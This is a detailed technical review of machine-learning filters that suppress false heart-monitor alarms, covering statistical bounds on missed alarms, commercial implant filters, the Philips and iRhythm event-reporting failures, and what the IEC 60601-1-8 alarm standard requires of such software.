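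A model that also uses data from after the alarm can silence many more false alarms. Farayola, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings*, trained a model that, according to the physics-informed abstract, used all six minutes of each recording, including the minute after the alarm. About 95% of the alarms it let through were true. It still silenced 6% of true alarms, and a hospital using it would have to delay every VT alarm by a minute.

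### Training a model to predict blood pressure

*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* applies the idea behind the 2015 pulse checks to the way a network learns. During training, the network has to do more than classify alarms:

1. It condenses ten seconds of waveforms into a set of internal features and uses them to estimate whether the alarm is true.
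2. From the same features, it estimates six numbers. Three describe the heartbeat: its rate, its strength and the share of each beat during which the heart ejects blood. The other three describe how stretchy the arteries are and how much they resist flow.
3. A simple simulation turns these numbers into a blood-pressure wave.
4. Where the patient had an arterial line, training compares the simulated wave with the measured one. It then adjusts the network to reduce both this mismatch and the classification errors.

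The simulation treats the arteries as an elastic chamber that fills with each heartbeat and drains through a narrow outlet. Physiologists call this a Windkessel model. Its main equation is

C × dP/dt = Q − P/R

where P is the pressure in the chamber, Q the flow from the heart, R the resistance of the outlet and C the stretchiness of the walls. If the network mistakes electrode noise for a fast heartbeat, its features should produce the wrong pressure wave, and training should discourage them. The developers remove the simulation after training, so the finished model also works for patients without an arterial line.

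It is unclear how much the physics contributes. All the versions compared here were trained on data with artificial noise and sensor faults added. The network scored 81.7 with no reconstruction task, 84.2 when an ordinary network did the reconstruction and 85.1 with the simulation. The 0.9-point gain from using the simulation instead of an ordinary network is smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The mismatch in blood pressure also fell by only 2% to 3% during training. The developers argue that the task helps by restricting what the network can learn, even though the simulated waves fit poorly. Their results are equally consistent with almost any sensible second task helping.

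In a single-run test of the model with faulty signals, removing the blood-pressure signal lowered the score by 1.3 points, while replacing it with random noise lowered it by 5.0. For the finger sensor, the losses were 4.9 and 6.4 points. The model receives a marker for each missing channel, but a channel full of noise still counts as present. So a sensor that has fallen off may do less harm than one that is loose. A hospital could blank out bad channels before they reach the model if it could detect them reliably.

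### Sound, silence or defer

Syed and Yasaei's model also estimates the probability that each alarm is true, but they use two thresholds. The software silences alarms with probabilities at or below the lower threshold, sounds those at or above the upper one, and defers the rest to a person.

Syed and Yasaei set the upper threshold as high as they could while still sounding at least 95% of the true alarms in their tuning data. Up to 5% of true alarms might therefore not sound, though a reviewer would see most of these. They report that their policy "kept" 98.5% of true alarms, which includes those deferred to a reviewer.

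The lower threshold was chosen so that at most 5% of silenced alarms would be true. On the official test set, the policy silenced about 75% of false alarms and between one and three true ones, depending on the training run.

| Alarms silenced | True alarms among them | Missed-alarm rate | Real share of silenced alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 259 | 3 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.4% |

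This policy silenced about 24 fewer false alarms and two fewer true ones than the same model tuned for the Challenge score. It is therefore the better choice for a hospital that considers one missed alarm worse than 12 false ones.

The filter missed only three true alarms in its worst run, so even a few wrong labels matter. Experts initially disagreed on 54 of the 482 test alarms. If three of their final verdicts were wrong, there would be as many labeling errors as missed alarms in that run.

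Deferral helps only if the model's errors have low confidence. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, tested a network on 498 recordings from the 2015 competition. It made 117 errors, 85 of them with more than 80% confidence. Deferring every alarm below that level would not have prevented those 85 errors. The network was weak, silencing 65 of 158 true alarms, so better models may make fewer high-confidence errors.

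Syed and Yasaei tried to solve this problem with a second output that rates signal quality. The software would silence an alarm only if it was probably false and the signals looked reliable. When the researchers added a slow drift to the ECG, the reliability rating fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the probability hardly changed. But using the rating never let the software silence more false alarms within the same limit. It sometimes made the software safer, but only because the software silenced fewer alarms. The researchers suggest that the output may have learned to recognise the artificial faults used in training, which are not necessarily the conditions in which the model makes mistakes.

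### From an observed share to an upper limit

Suppose a developer tests a threshold on stored alarms and finds that 2% of the silenced alarms were true. The long-run share could be higher, because the sample may understate it by chance. Syed and Yasaei therefore calculate the highest share still reasonably compatible with the sample.

If the software silences n alarms and k of them are true, the upper limit is the share q for which

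P(k or fewer true alarms among n) = 0.05

This probability comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in n independent trials. Statisticians call the result an exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. When k is zero, the equation becomes (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 59 silenced alarms and no true ones among them, q is just under 5%.

A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one is more likely to find one that passes by luck. Syed and Yasaei correct for this by dividing the 5% error allowance by the number of candidates. With 59 candidates, each has to pass at 0.05/59, or about 0.00085. They also tried 885 candidates, combining the 59 probability thresholds with 15 levels of the reliability rating. The table shows how many silenced alarms the calibration sample must contain for a candidate to pass when none of those alarms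 is true.

| Limit on the real share | One candidate | 59 candidates | 885 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 68 | 93 |
| 5% | 59 | 138 | 191 |
| 2% | 149 | 351 | 485 |
| 1% | 299 | 704 | 974 |

Any true alarm among those silenced pushes these numbers up.

The correction for multiple thresholds made a clear difference in a larger internal test. Syed and Yasaei divided all 5,037 alarms into five groups, tested on each group in turn and trained the model three times for each, which gave 15 runs. When they chose the threshold only by checking that the observed share of real alarms silenced was below 5%, the share on new alarms exceeded 5% in 10 of the 15 runs. With the exact bound but no correction, it exceeded 5% in 3 of the 14 runs that produced a policy. With both, it never exceeded 5%, but the filter silenced only 57% of false alarms on average, compared with 83% with the simplest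 method.

Trying more candidate thresholds can therefore make a run less likely to pass. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers chose the threshold on one part of the calibration data and calculated the bound on another. With 30 candidates, 7 of 15 runs passed, but with 885 only 1 did. Only 1 run passed with 3 candidates as well, probably because so small a set rarely included a good threshold.

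The method mostly failed at a stricter budget of 2%. None of the 15 internal runs passed, and only one of the three runs on the official split did. When no threshold passes, the policy silences nothing, which is safe but useless. Syed and Yasaei had 1,661 labelled calibration alarms for their official model, and estimate that it would need 2,000 to 3,000 to pass at 2% in every run. The weaker models in the internal test would need more than 8,000, which is more than VTaC contains.

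### A low real share can hide many missed alarms

Syed and Yasaei also tried a looser budget of 10%, and all 15 internal runs passed. The filter silenced 10,138 alarms, of which 690 (6.8%) were true, so it stayed within the budget. But the test contained 4,323 true alarms (1,441 alarms counted once for each of three training runs), so the missed-alarm rate was 16%. Under the 5% budget, the same family of policies silenced 105 true alarms, a missed-alarm rate of 2.4%.

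A simple formula links the two measures. If t is the share of all alarms that are true, f the false-alarm reduction and s the real share of silenced alarms, then

missed-alarm rate = f × s/(1 − s) × (1 − t)/t

For the 10% budget, this is 0.876 × 0.073 × 2.5, or 16%.

The last factor means that the same budget permits more missed alarms where fewer alarms are true. *Ventricular tachycardia and in hospital mortality* cites a study, evidently the San Francisco one, that counted 3,861 VT alarms among 461 intensive care patients in one month. Of those alarms, 13% were true. The table shows the missed-alarm rate if a filter silences 75% of false alarms and uses its whole budget.

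| Budget for the real share | 28.6% of alarms true (VTaC) | 13% of alarms true (San Francisco) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 21% | 56% |

A 5% budget offers no protection when fewer than 5% of alarms are true. Only 3% of the ventricular bradycardia alarms in San Francisco were true, so a filter could silence all of those alarms and still meet the budget.

A reviewer looking through silenced alarms can still use the real share to estimate how many are true, but it can't serve as the only safety limit. Syed and Yasaei make the same point when they call the missed-alarm rate the figure "a clinician would ask about" and advise readers to rely only on their 5% results.

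A developer can limit the missed-alarm rate directly. For comparison, Syed and Yasaei tested split conformal prediction, a standard method that limits the share of true alarms falling in the range to be silenced. With the limit set at 5%, it silenced 68% of false alarms. The guarantee holds only on average over many calibration samples, so any one hospital could exceed the limit. Still, the limit means the same thing when the number of false alarms changes, because it is a share of true alarms only.

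### How many true alarms a test needs

Developers can put an upper limit on the missed-alarm rate with the same binomial arithmetic, counting only true alarms. If the real missed-alarm rate is m, the chance that a filter silences none of n independent true alarms is (1 − m)^n. If a filter silences none, the upper 95% confidence limit on m is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| True alarms in the test, none silenced | The missed-alarm rate could still be |
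|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 137 | 2.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,441 | 0.2% |

The 2015 test set contains six true ventricular fibrillation alarms, so a program that let all six sound could still silence more than a third of such alarms in use. Wu and colleagues report that their network kept 100% of true fibrillation alarms when they retrained it on the public competition data, but their other figures imply that this test included only two such alarms.

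To show that a filter silences fewer than 1% of true alarms, a test needs 299 true alarms if the filter silences none of them, 473 if it silences one, and 773 if it silences three. The VTaC test set has 137, so even a run that silenced none of them could not have shown a rate below 2%. The three runs of the certified policy silenced one to three true alarms each, and the upper limits on their rates range from 3.4% to 5.6%.

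Pretraining on unlabelled recordings can reduce the number of labelled alarms needed to train a model, but not the number needed to test it.

The data are weaker for the alarms that matter most. VTaC has no clinical information about the patients, so nobody can tell whether the silenced alarms were for short runs that stopped by themselves or for lethal arrhythmias. The San Francisco units recorded 12 life-threatening VT episodes in a month. At that rate, collecting 299 such episodes from 77 beds would take about two years.

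### Patients without a pulse signal

A limit for all alarms together can also hide a higher risk for some patients. Syed and Yasaei compared recordings that had a usable pulse signal with the 6% that had none. Under the 5% budget, 16 of the 213 alarms silenced in the group without a pulse signal were true (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) in recordings with all signals. The policy met its overall budget, but the group without a pulse signal exceeded 5% in two of the three training runs.

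The counts include the same alarms up to three times, so the 16 may represent only about six different alarms. The counts also don't show that a true alarm was more likely to be silenced if it had no pulse signal, because the share of silenced alarms that were true would also be higher if more of the alarms in that group were true to begin with. But the difference was in the same direction in all three runs, and also under the 10% budget. A plausible reason is that the model has only the ECG to use when there is no pulse signal.

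As a precaution, the filter could sound every alarm that comes without a pulse signal. In these two groups, it would then have silenced only 3% fewer false alarms and 8% fewer true ones. Calculating a separate bound for the small group is much harder because that group contains so few alarms.

The researchers could divide the patients only by missing signals, because VTaC does not include age, diagnosis, hospital or type of monitor. The public data also do not identify patients whose ordinary heartbeats have wide QRS complexes, an obvious group to check because their ECGs can resemble VT all the time.

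### When one patient sets off many alarms

All these bounds treat each alarm as an independent trial, which repeated alarms from one patient are not.

This can badly distort a result. In San Francisco, about 502 VT alarms (13%) were true, and 334 of those came from the single patient with the implanted device. A filter that recognised that patient's rhythm every time but silenced 10% of everyone else's true alarms would silence 17 of the 502. Its overall missed-alarm rate would be 3.4%, although the rate among the other patients would be 10%.

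VTaC takes at most five alarms from each recording, but still averages 2.2 per recording. The effect on the bound depends on how similar the alarms from the same recording are. If 299 true alarms came from 30 patients, and the filter always treated a patient's alarms alike, the test would contain only 30 independent results. Even if the filter silenced none of those alarms, the result would be compatible with a 9.5% chance that it silences every true alarm from a new patient. Most real cases lie between this extreme and full independence.

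Syed and Yasaei checked for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole recordings and recalculating the share of real alarms silenced. None of their decisions changed. But if the original sample contains no silenced real alarms, every new sample drawn from it will contain none either, however small the original is. They also had no patient identifiers, so recordings from one patient could have ended up in both the training and test data. The physics-informed abstract calls the official split "patient-level", but the public data isn't enough to confirm that.

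### New hospitals and new monitors

A bound calculated on one hospital's alarms applies to another hospital only if their alarms are similar. Wu and colleagues ran the 2015 winner's fixed rules on three collections of VT alarms, a rare test of one unchanged program in different places.

| Collection | True alarms silenced | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|
| VTaC, three hospitals | 6% | 63% |
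| MIMIC II, one hospital | 14% | 49% |
| 2015 competition, public recordings | 24% | 85% |

The last row appears to rest on only 17 true alarms, so its 24% is very uncertain. The difference between the first two rows is more informative. A hospital like the one in MIMIC II that relied on the VTaC result would have expected to silence 6% of true VT alarms but would have silenced 14%. Different experts labelled the collections, which may explain part of the gap.

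Retraining on local data helps. When Wu and colleagues retrained their own network on MIMIC II, it silenced about 6% of true alarms, the same as on VTaC, but only 60% of false alarms, compared with 87% on VTaC. A hospital that retrains a network may therefore keep the missed-alarm rate steady but silence a much smaller share of false alarms.

Some methods did not perform well on new datasets, even after retraining. Lehman and colleagues tested a generative model, which classifies an alarm by how well it can reconstruct the waveform. It had outperformed its rivals on MIMIC II, but on VTaC it silenced 15% of true alarms and only 52% of false ones. The researchers suggest several reasons: in MIMIC II, more than half of the alarms were true, every patient had an arterial line, and all the monitors belonged to one system.

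None of these tests shows what happens when a hospital installs a model trained elsewhere and leaves it unchanged. VTaC comes from three hospitals, but its official split mixes their data in both the training and test sets. The data have no hospital labels, so researchers can't train on two hospitals and test on the third. Syed and Yasaei did not test their policy on data from outside VTaC.

A new monitor can invalidate a bound even in the same hospital, because it changes which alarms reach the filter. The San Francisco monitors required six ventricular beats in a row for a VT alarm, while the VTaC experts accepted five. If a hospital switched from a five-beat rule to a six-beat rule, five-beat runs would no longer reach the filter, and the mix of true and false alarms would change.

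A hospital could instead calculate its own bound. If 13% of its VT alarms were true, it would have to label about 2,300 alarms to find 299 true ones. The San Francisco units had that many VT alarms in less than three weeks, but most of the true alarms came from one patient. If the hospital applied VTaC's limit of five alarms per recording, the 299 would have to come from at least 60 recordings, which would take longer to collect.

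## Heart monitors outside hospital: an alert filter in use and two failures to pass on events

Learned filters already withhold heart alerts from clinics. These alerts come from implanted monitors rather than bedside ones, and the monitors watch for occasional rhythm problems in people living at home. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes the device as about a third of the size of an AAA battery and able to monitor a patient from under the skin for up to three years. When it detects an abnormal rhythm, it saves the ECG and sends it to the manufacturer's servers for clinic staff to review later.

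Two other home-monitoring systems, from Philips and iRhythm, failed for years to pass on serious events. One failure was caused by a wrong setting and the other by a design limit. Neither involved a learned model misjudging an ECG, but a hospital that put a filter between its monitors and its nurses could lose alarms in the same ways.

### How AccuRhythm AI works

The main example of a filter in use is AccuRhythm AI, from the device company Medtronic. It checks alerts for atrial fibrillation and for pauses between heartbeats. A neural network on Medtronic's servers labels each episode "false" or "true or indeterminate", and the clinic does not see those labelled false. Uncertain episodes reach the clinic as ordinary alerts. Some episodes bypass the filter, including atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour, pauses in patients who rarely have them, and episodes that coincide with symptoms.

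The FDA cleared the filter for Medtronic's LINQ II monitor on 11 June 2021 and for the older Reveal LINQ on 5 April 2023 (clearance letter, 2023). Medtronic's public summaries for both clearances state that the filter met its test criteria, but give neither the criteria nor the results. The 2021 summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor, Zelda AI ECG Classification System*, describes only bench testing. The network does not learn while in use, but an agreed plan in that summary allows Medtronic to retrain it or change its threshold if sensitivity or specificity improves and no other measure gets worse. A new threshold alone would rarely qualify, because it usually improves one of these two measures and worsens the other.

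*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medtronic trained the filter on more than a million expert-labelled ECGs. It describes tests on 1,856 atrial fibrillation episodes from 955 patients and 2,766 pause episodes from 382 patients. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* gives the same results but puts the atrial fibrillation test set at 5,025 episodes, so the size of that set is uncertain.

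The table combines these results with figures from Medtronic (2021), Medtronic (2023) and Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms*.

| Monitor and version | False fibrillation alerts removed | True fibrillation alerts kept | False pause alerts removed | True pause alerts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINQ II, first version | 74.1% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 100% |
| LINQ II, second version | 88.2% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 100% |
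| Reveal LINQ | 89.5% | 98.2% | 78.4% | 99.9% |

On the older monitor, the filter silences 1.8% of true fibrillation alerts, more than twice the 0.8% on the newer one. Medtronic switched it on for every Reveal LINQ in the United States, Australia and New Zealand with a single server update. The 100% figure for pauses is less certain than 2,766 episodes might suggest, because each patient contributed about seven on average and only some of the episodes were true pauses.

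### What happened when clinics used it

Katapadi and colleagues compared 6,109 patients whose monitors used the filter with 13,211 whose monitors did not, across 140 US clinics. Clinics using the filter received 58.5% fewer alerts that needed no action. The researchers estimated that this would save 559 staff hours a year at a clinic with 600 patients. Medtronic advertises a saving of about 401 hours for every 200 LINQ II patients, roughly twice as much per patient.

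Medtronic paid the study's open-access fee, and two of its employees were co-authors. The study compared different devices and did not adjust for differences between patients. The reduction was 50.1% when compared with Medtronic's own unfiltered monitors.

The study did not measure how many true alerts the filter silenced. The clinics' data came from Octagos Health, a company that reviews incoming alerts, and an independent heart specialist rechecked a random sample of up to 15% of the company's transmissions. The specialist could find alerts that Octagos had wrongly dismissed, but probably not those that Medtronic's filter had removed before they reached Octagos.

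Two European studies found smaller reductions than Medtronic's tests. Arabia, Calvi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence*, studied 800 patients and found that the filter removed 62% of false pause alerts and 33% of false fibrillation alerts. All the remaining false alerts came from patients whose main heartbeat spike measured less than 0.4 millivolts, so better implant placement might reduce them. The researchers concluded that the filter preserved diagnostic accuracy, but their abstract gives no count of true alerts lost.

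Alexander and colleagues followed 445 patients at four Scottish hospitals, nearly all with the older monitor, before and after the health service switched the filter on in May 2025. Staff had 4,261 alerts to review in the first period and 2,509 in the second, a fall of 41%. The filter removed 1,007 of the 3,516 alerts that arrived in the second period, or 29%. The rest of the fall came from 745 fewer alerts arriving in the second period than in the first. A shorter second period may explain some of this difference, because the paper describes twelve months of follow-up after the switch but appeared in April 2026, eleven months after it.

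The Scottish researchers did not assess what happened to patients, and they report no expert review of the 1,007 silenced alerts. If the filter kept 98.2% of true alerts, as in Medtronic's test, it would have silenced at most about 46 true ones, assuming every alert that staff still saw was true. At the review speed the researchers assumed, an expert could have checked all 1,007 in about 200 hours, roughly the time the filter saved in a year. A random sample of 300 would have taken about 60 hours.

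Researchers also use the filter to decide which arrhythmias were real. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis* applied Medtronic's algorithms to the pause and fast-rhythm alerts it counted. If a filter silences a certain kind of true episode, a study like this will undercount those episodes, and readers can't detect the error from its results.

### Other filters, and two in a row

Software from Biotronik, a competitor, labels some episodes as false but leaves them visible to staff. This saves less work than hiding them, but clinicians can disagree with a label and the company can learn from the software's mistakes.

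Other filters show a trade-off similar to Medtronic's. In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, a filter tested on patients of the monitoring platform Implicity removed 215 of 283 false episodes and wrongly dismissed 7 of 516 true ones. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* summarises studies of several manufacturers' filters, which removed 42% to 73% of false alerts and kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers. The filter in *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* kept every true episode, but they came from only 39 patients.

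A clinic may put a second filter after the manufacturer's. Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts*, tested one on episodes from four manufacturers' monitors. The filter kept 98.3% of true episodes from monitors that already had a filter. If the first filter keeps 99.2% of true episodes and the second keeps 98.3% of what remains, together they miss 2.5%, about three times the 0.8% missed by the first alone. Katapadi and colleagues warn that too many layers may reduce sensitivity, and that nobody has data on how each layer performs before and after the others.

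### Philips: two years with an analysis step switched off

Philips runs a service for patients who wear an ECG sensor at home. The sensor sends suspicious events to central software, which passes them to technicians. The technicians decide whether to notify the patient's doctor. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, the software failed to send some events to a technician between July 2022 and July 2024. Some of these met the criteria for notifying the doctor, including cases of ventricular tachycardia, atrial fibrillation, pauses and heart block.

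The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces the failure to a disabled step called Secondary Analysis. Philips described this as a configuration problem, and the FDA recorded the cause as "use error". The affected versions ran from 6.5 to 7.4, so the fault apparently persisted through several updates. One copy of the software served 41,282 customers across the country, so a single wrong setting could affect all of them.

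The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and had received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem. These reports do not show how many patients would have avoided harm if their doctors had known sooner.

Philips found the fault itself, though the FDA's notices do not explain how. It wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025) dates the FDA's announcement to 13 January 2025. Doctors then had to log in to a website and choose which patients' recordings Philips should reprocess. Any urgent event this revealed would appear in the new report, but Philips would not notify the practice through its usual channels for urgent events.

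A doctor had no obvious reason to question an incomplete report. The technicians could not notice a particular event that never reached them, although someone might have noticed that the technicians were receiving fewer events.

### iRhythm: a limit on how many events a patch could send

iRhythm's Zio AT is a patch that records a patient's ECG for up to 14 days and sends selected events while the patient wears it. As the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) explains, it could send at most 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically. After a patch reached a limit, the doctor would learn of further events of that type only from the final report, once the patient had stopped wearing it.

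FDA inspectors who visited in July and August 2022 found that iRhythm had received 28 complaints since June 2019 about severe episodes that the patch had not reported during wear because of the limit on automatic events. One patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the customer complained that the report came a week later. Another patient's doctor had asked for immediate notice of dangerous rhythms. That patient died after ventricular tachycardia, fibrillation and asystole, and iRhythm notified the doctor eight days later. A second patient died after heart block and asystole.

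Even an immediate message to a doctor's office would probably not have brought a defibrillator to a patient at home in time. An earlier warning of heart block or tachycardia might have helped, but we can't tell from the complaints whether it would have.

iRhythm's instructions did not tell doctors about the limit. A small alert on the report appeared near the limit, without an explanation. The patient's manual explained that the equipment does not flash or make noise when it is working normally, and it did not flash or make noise when the limit stopped transmissions either. Like the nurses in Boston, these patients had reason to trust silence.

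The patch's clearance excluded critical care patients, but iRhythm advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients", who are also the most likely to need more than the 500 transmissions allowed. Electrode noise could also use up the allowance if the software mistook it for abnormal rhythms.

A second fault held back data on patients whose registration was incomplete. iRhythm had known about it since at least 2017. In some of the 39 cases inspectors reviewed, the missing details were for billing or insurance and were not needed to identify the patient. iRhythm replied that Medicare billing rules required the information.

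iRhythm argued that the transmission limit was a known design limitation, not a defect. The FDA answered that patches were reaching it more often than the design had assumed. In September 2022 iRhythm began a recall that updated its instructions, as RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022) records. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA later cleared design and labelling changes and that the device remained on the market.

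iRhythm learned of both deaths on 25 October 2021 and had 30 days to report them to the FDA. The FDA received the reports in September and December 2022, after its inspection.

### Checks that would have found the missing events

Philips could have compared the number of events entering its system with the number leaving it:

events received = events passed on + events withheld on purpose + events waiting

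If the two sides differ, the system has lost something. A daily count would have revealed the fault within days, unless the software recorded the unreviewed events as deliberately withheld. In that case the totals would match, but the number withheld should have jumped in July 2022. A hospital with a learned filter can watch for a similar jump.

Staff can also send known dangerous rhythms through the live system and confirm that they arrive. If a fault loses 10% of events at random, the chance that 29 test events all get through is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so hourly tests would probably expose the fault in little more than a day. To find a fault that affects only one rhythm or one group of monitors, staff need to test that rhythm or group specifically.

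These tests would have missed iRhythm's limit if they used a new patch, because it would have sent the first 500 events normally, so engineers would have had to test a patch past its limit. More simply, iRhythm could have compared the severe events in each final report with those it had sent during wear, since each finished patch held a complete recording.

Averages across all patients can hide this kind of failure. In Scotland, 7% of patients produced more than 90% of the alerts. A transmission limit would affect few patients in such a group but could withhold a large share of their events. A hospital should look at withheld alarms per patient as well as in total.

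None of these counts would show that a learned filter had misclassified an ECG, because the filter would record the true alarm as intentionally withheld. Finding those errors still takes expert review.

### How often human technicians miss arrhythmias

A hospital or clinic should compare a filter's errors with those of the people who would otherwise do the work. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared a model called DeepRhythmAI with 167 certified technicians on the same 14,606 home recordings, which averaged 14 days. Panels of heart specialists then judged 5,235 short extracts without knowing what the model or technicians had decided.

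The study counted five kinds of critical arrhythmia, including ventricular tachycardia of at least 10 seconds and atrial fibrillation of at least 30.

| | Model | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a missed critical arrhythmia, per 1,000 | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| Sensitivity, all critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Sensitivity, ventricular tachycardia | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Share of reported ventricular tachycardia that was real | 27.2% | 67.7% |

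The model missed far fewer arrhythmias but raised more false findings, about one for every 6 recordings compared with one for every 14. That is roughly 95 more false findings per 1,000 patients. When the researchers did not count confusion between two critical arrhythmias as an error, the model missed 37 fewer patients per 1,000. It therefore raised about 2.6 more false findings for each additional patient it found, which is a good trade even at the 2015 competition's weight of five for a missed alarm.

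The gap between the model and the technicians was wider in longer recordings. Technicians were about 8 times as likely as the model to miss an arrhythmia in recordings of one or two days, and 18 times as likely in those of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest fatigue and information overload as possible explanations, but they did not test either.

The technicians also used older software that marked events for them to check, and it may have caused some of their misses. They had one advantage, because they knew the patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, which the model was not given. Medicalgorithmics, which makes both the model and the recorder, employed some of the study's authors, though the steering group met without them. The study could not count events that both the model and the technicians missed, so the real sensitivity of both may be lower than reported.

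DeepRhythmAI analyzes the whole recording and can find events that other software overlooked. AccuRhythm analyzes only the episodes that an implant has already detected, and staff still read what it passes on, so its misses add to theirs. Technicians in the study found 90.5% of patients with atrial fibrillation. If a filter first removed 0.8% of those cases, they would find 89.8%, unless the lighter workload helped them read more accurately. To get back to 90.5%, they would have to find 91.2% of the remaining cases. That seems achievable, but none of the AccuRhythm studies described here measured whether it happens.

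### What does not carry over to intensive care

When a heart monitor misses an event at home, doctors often have another chance to find the problem. They look for atrial fibrillation largely to prevent a later stroke, and a patient who has one episode may well have another. Johnson and colleagues counted a miss only when every episode of an arrhythmia in a recording went undetected. That standard would not count a miss if a bedside filter silenced the first alarm for ventricular tachycardia but sounded the second an hour later.

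The manufacturers exclude the patients whom intensive care units treat. Philips's software is not for people with potentially life-threatening arrhythmias who need inpatient monitoring, and TechNation quotes a similar restriction for Zio AT. AccuRhythm's published accuracy covers atrial fibrillation and pauses, but not VT alarms, which are the hardest for bedside filters. Its electrodes sit under the skin, so they fall off or shift less easily than electrodes on an intensive care patient's chest. Intensive care has one advantage, which is that a bedside filter can usually check the ECG against a pulse signal.

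AccuRhythm's rule for long episodes is no help at the bedside either. It lets through any fibrillation that lasts more than an hour, which protects patients at risk of stroke, but a patient whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes. Philips could reprocess two years of recordings, and a late diagnosis may still have been useful for some patients, but reprocessing would come too late for a patient whose cardiac arrest alarm was silenced.

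Daily counts and hourly tests are also too slow to protect the first patient affected by a fault. A bedside monitor should sound the alarm itself if the filter does not respond within a few seconds, as the backup does in the Rotterdam proposal for nurses' handhelds. This would protect against a broken connection or a crashed program, but not against a setting like Philips's if the filter kept returning "false" on time.

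## IEC 60601-1-8: what the international alarm standard asks of software that withholds alarms

Philips and iRhythm both failed to pass on serious events, and users had little chance of noticing. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, contains rules that would catch some failures of this kind. It also permits software to suppress alarms if the manufacturer explains how the software selects them, and it sets no limit on the share of true alarms that the software may silence.

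As a running example of how the clauses apply in practice, suppose a manufacturer builds Syed and Yasaei's VT model into a bedside monitor. In its worst run, that model silenced 74% of false VT alarms and 2.2% of true ones.

### Which edition applies

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IEC (2003) published the first edition. The second edition followed in 2006, and CENELEC's *EN 60601-1-8:2007* (2007) reproduces it unchanged as a European standard. Edition 2.2, the current version as of December 2026, combines the 2006 text with the amendments in IEC (2012) and IEC (2020).

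The next change to the alarm rules may come as part of the parent standard, IEC 60601-1, which covers medical electrical equipment in general. For the 2020 amendment to the alarm standard, national committees chose 20 urgent issues and left the rest for a third edition, which they expected "sometime after 2024". IEC is now rewriting the parent standard, and PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, summarises a plan to merge it and its collateral standards, including the one on alarms, into a single document. The comment period for a draft part on user interface hazards closed in March 2026, according to the IEC project listing. In September, the testing company UL Solutions still described the new parent edition as upcoming.

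### Suppression as part of the alarm system

The standard uses the term "intelligent alarm system" for an alarm system that makes logical decisions from monitored data without a person intervening. One of its examples is a system that suppresses an alarm condition because a related, more urgent alarm has just sounded. Both the definition and the example were already in the 2003 edition.

The example is much safer than a VT filter, because staff have already heard the more urgent alarm. A VT filter may leave them with no signal at all. The definition covers both, and the manufacturer has the same duties for both.

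Clause 6.2 requires the instructions for use to give an overview of how the system determines an alarm condition, and it explicitly mentions neural networks. The instructions must also explain how the system ranks alarms, changes their priority or delays them. For the VT filter, the manufacturer could write that a learned model estimates the probability that each alarm is true and silences the alarm if that probability is below a threshold. Testers check compliance by reading the instructions. The clause does not require the manufacturer to give the threshold, describe the training data or mention the missed-alarm rate of 2.2%.

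An annex, reproduced on a commentary site in Har-El's *Subclause 6.2*, goes further and recommends that manufacturers validate these algorithms for the people who will use them and the places where they will be used. This is guidance because the passage says "should", and the standard uses "shall" for requirements.

Disclosure also does little to help a nurse at the bedside. Har-El's *How to use this guide* argues that users are unlikely to read all the instructions and will have forgotten most of them by the time they need them. The overview is more useful to the engineers who choose a hospital's monitors, but they can't compare two filters if neither manufacturer publishes its error rates.

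### Before or after the alarm condition

Clause 6.3.1 requires a visual signal for every alarm condition, but requires sound only where the manufacturer determines through risk assessment that it is needed. A filter that runs after the device has detected an alarm condition may therefore remove only the sound, and only where the risk assessment allows it, whereas a filter that helps decide whether an alarm condition exists can prevent both signals.

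If the monitor registers a VT alarm condition and the filter then classifies it as false, the filter may withhold the sound, but a light or message should remain. If the filter runs first and rejects the event, the monitor never registers an alarm condition, so it doesn't have to display anything. The standard calls a wrongly rejected event a "false negative alarm condition". Even if the model makes the same errors in both designs, the second also removes the light or message that a passing nurse might have seen.

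A manufacturer that builds its own monitor can choose either design, but a company that adds a filter to another manufacturer's monitor usually receives alarms the monitor has already declared.

Some manufacturers call their alarms something else, but the purpose of a signal decides whether the standard applies, according to Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers. The 2020 amendment defines an "advisory" as a message that staff do not depend on for safety, such as a normal laboratory result. A result that needs immediate action is an alarm condition.

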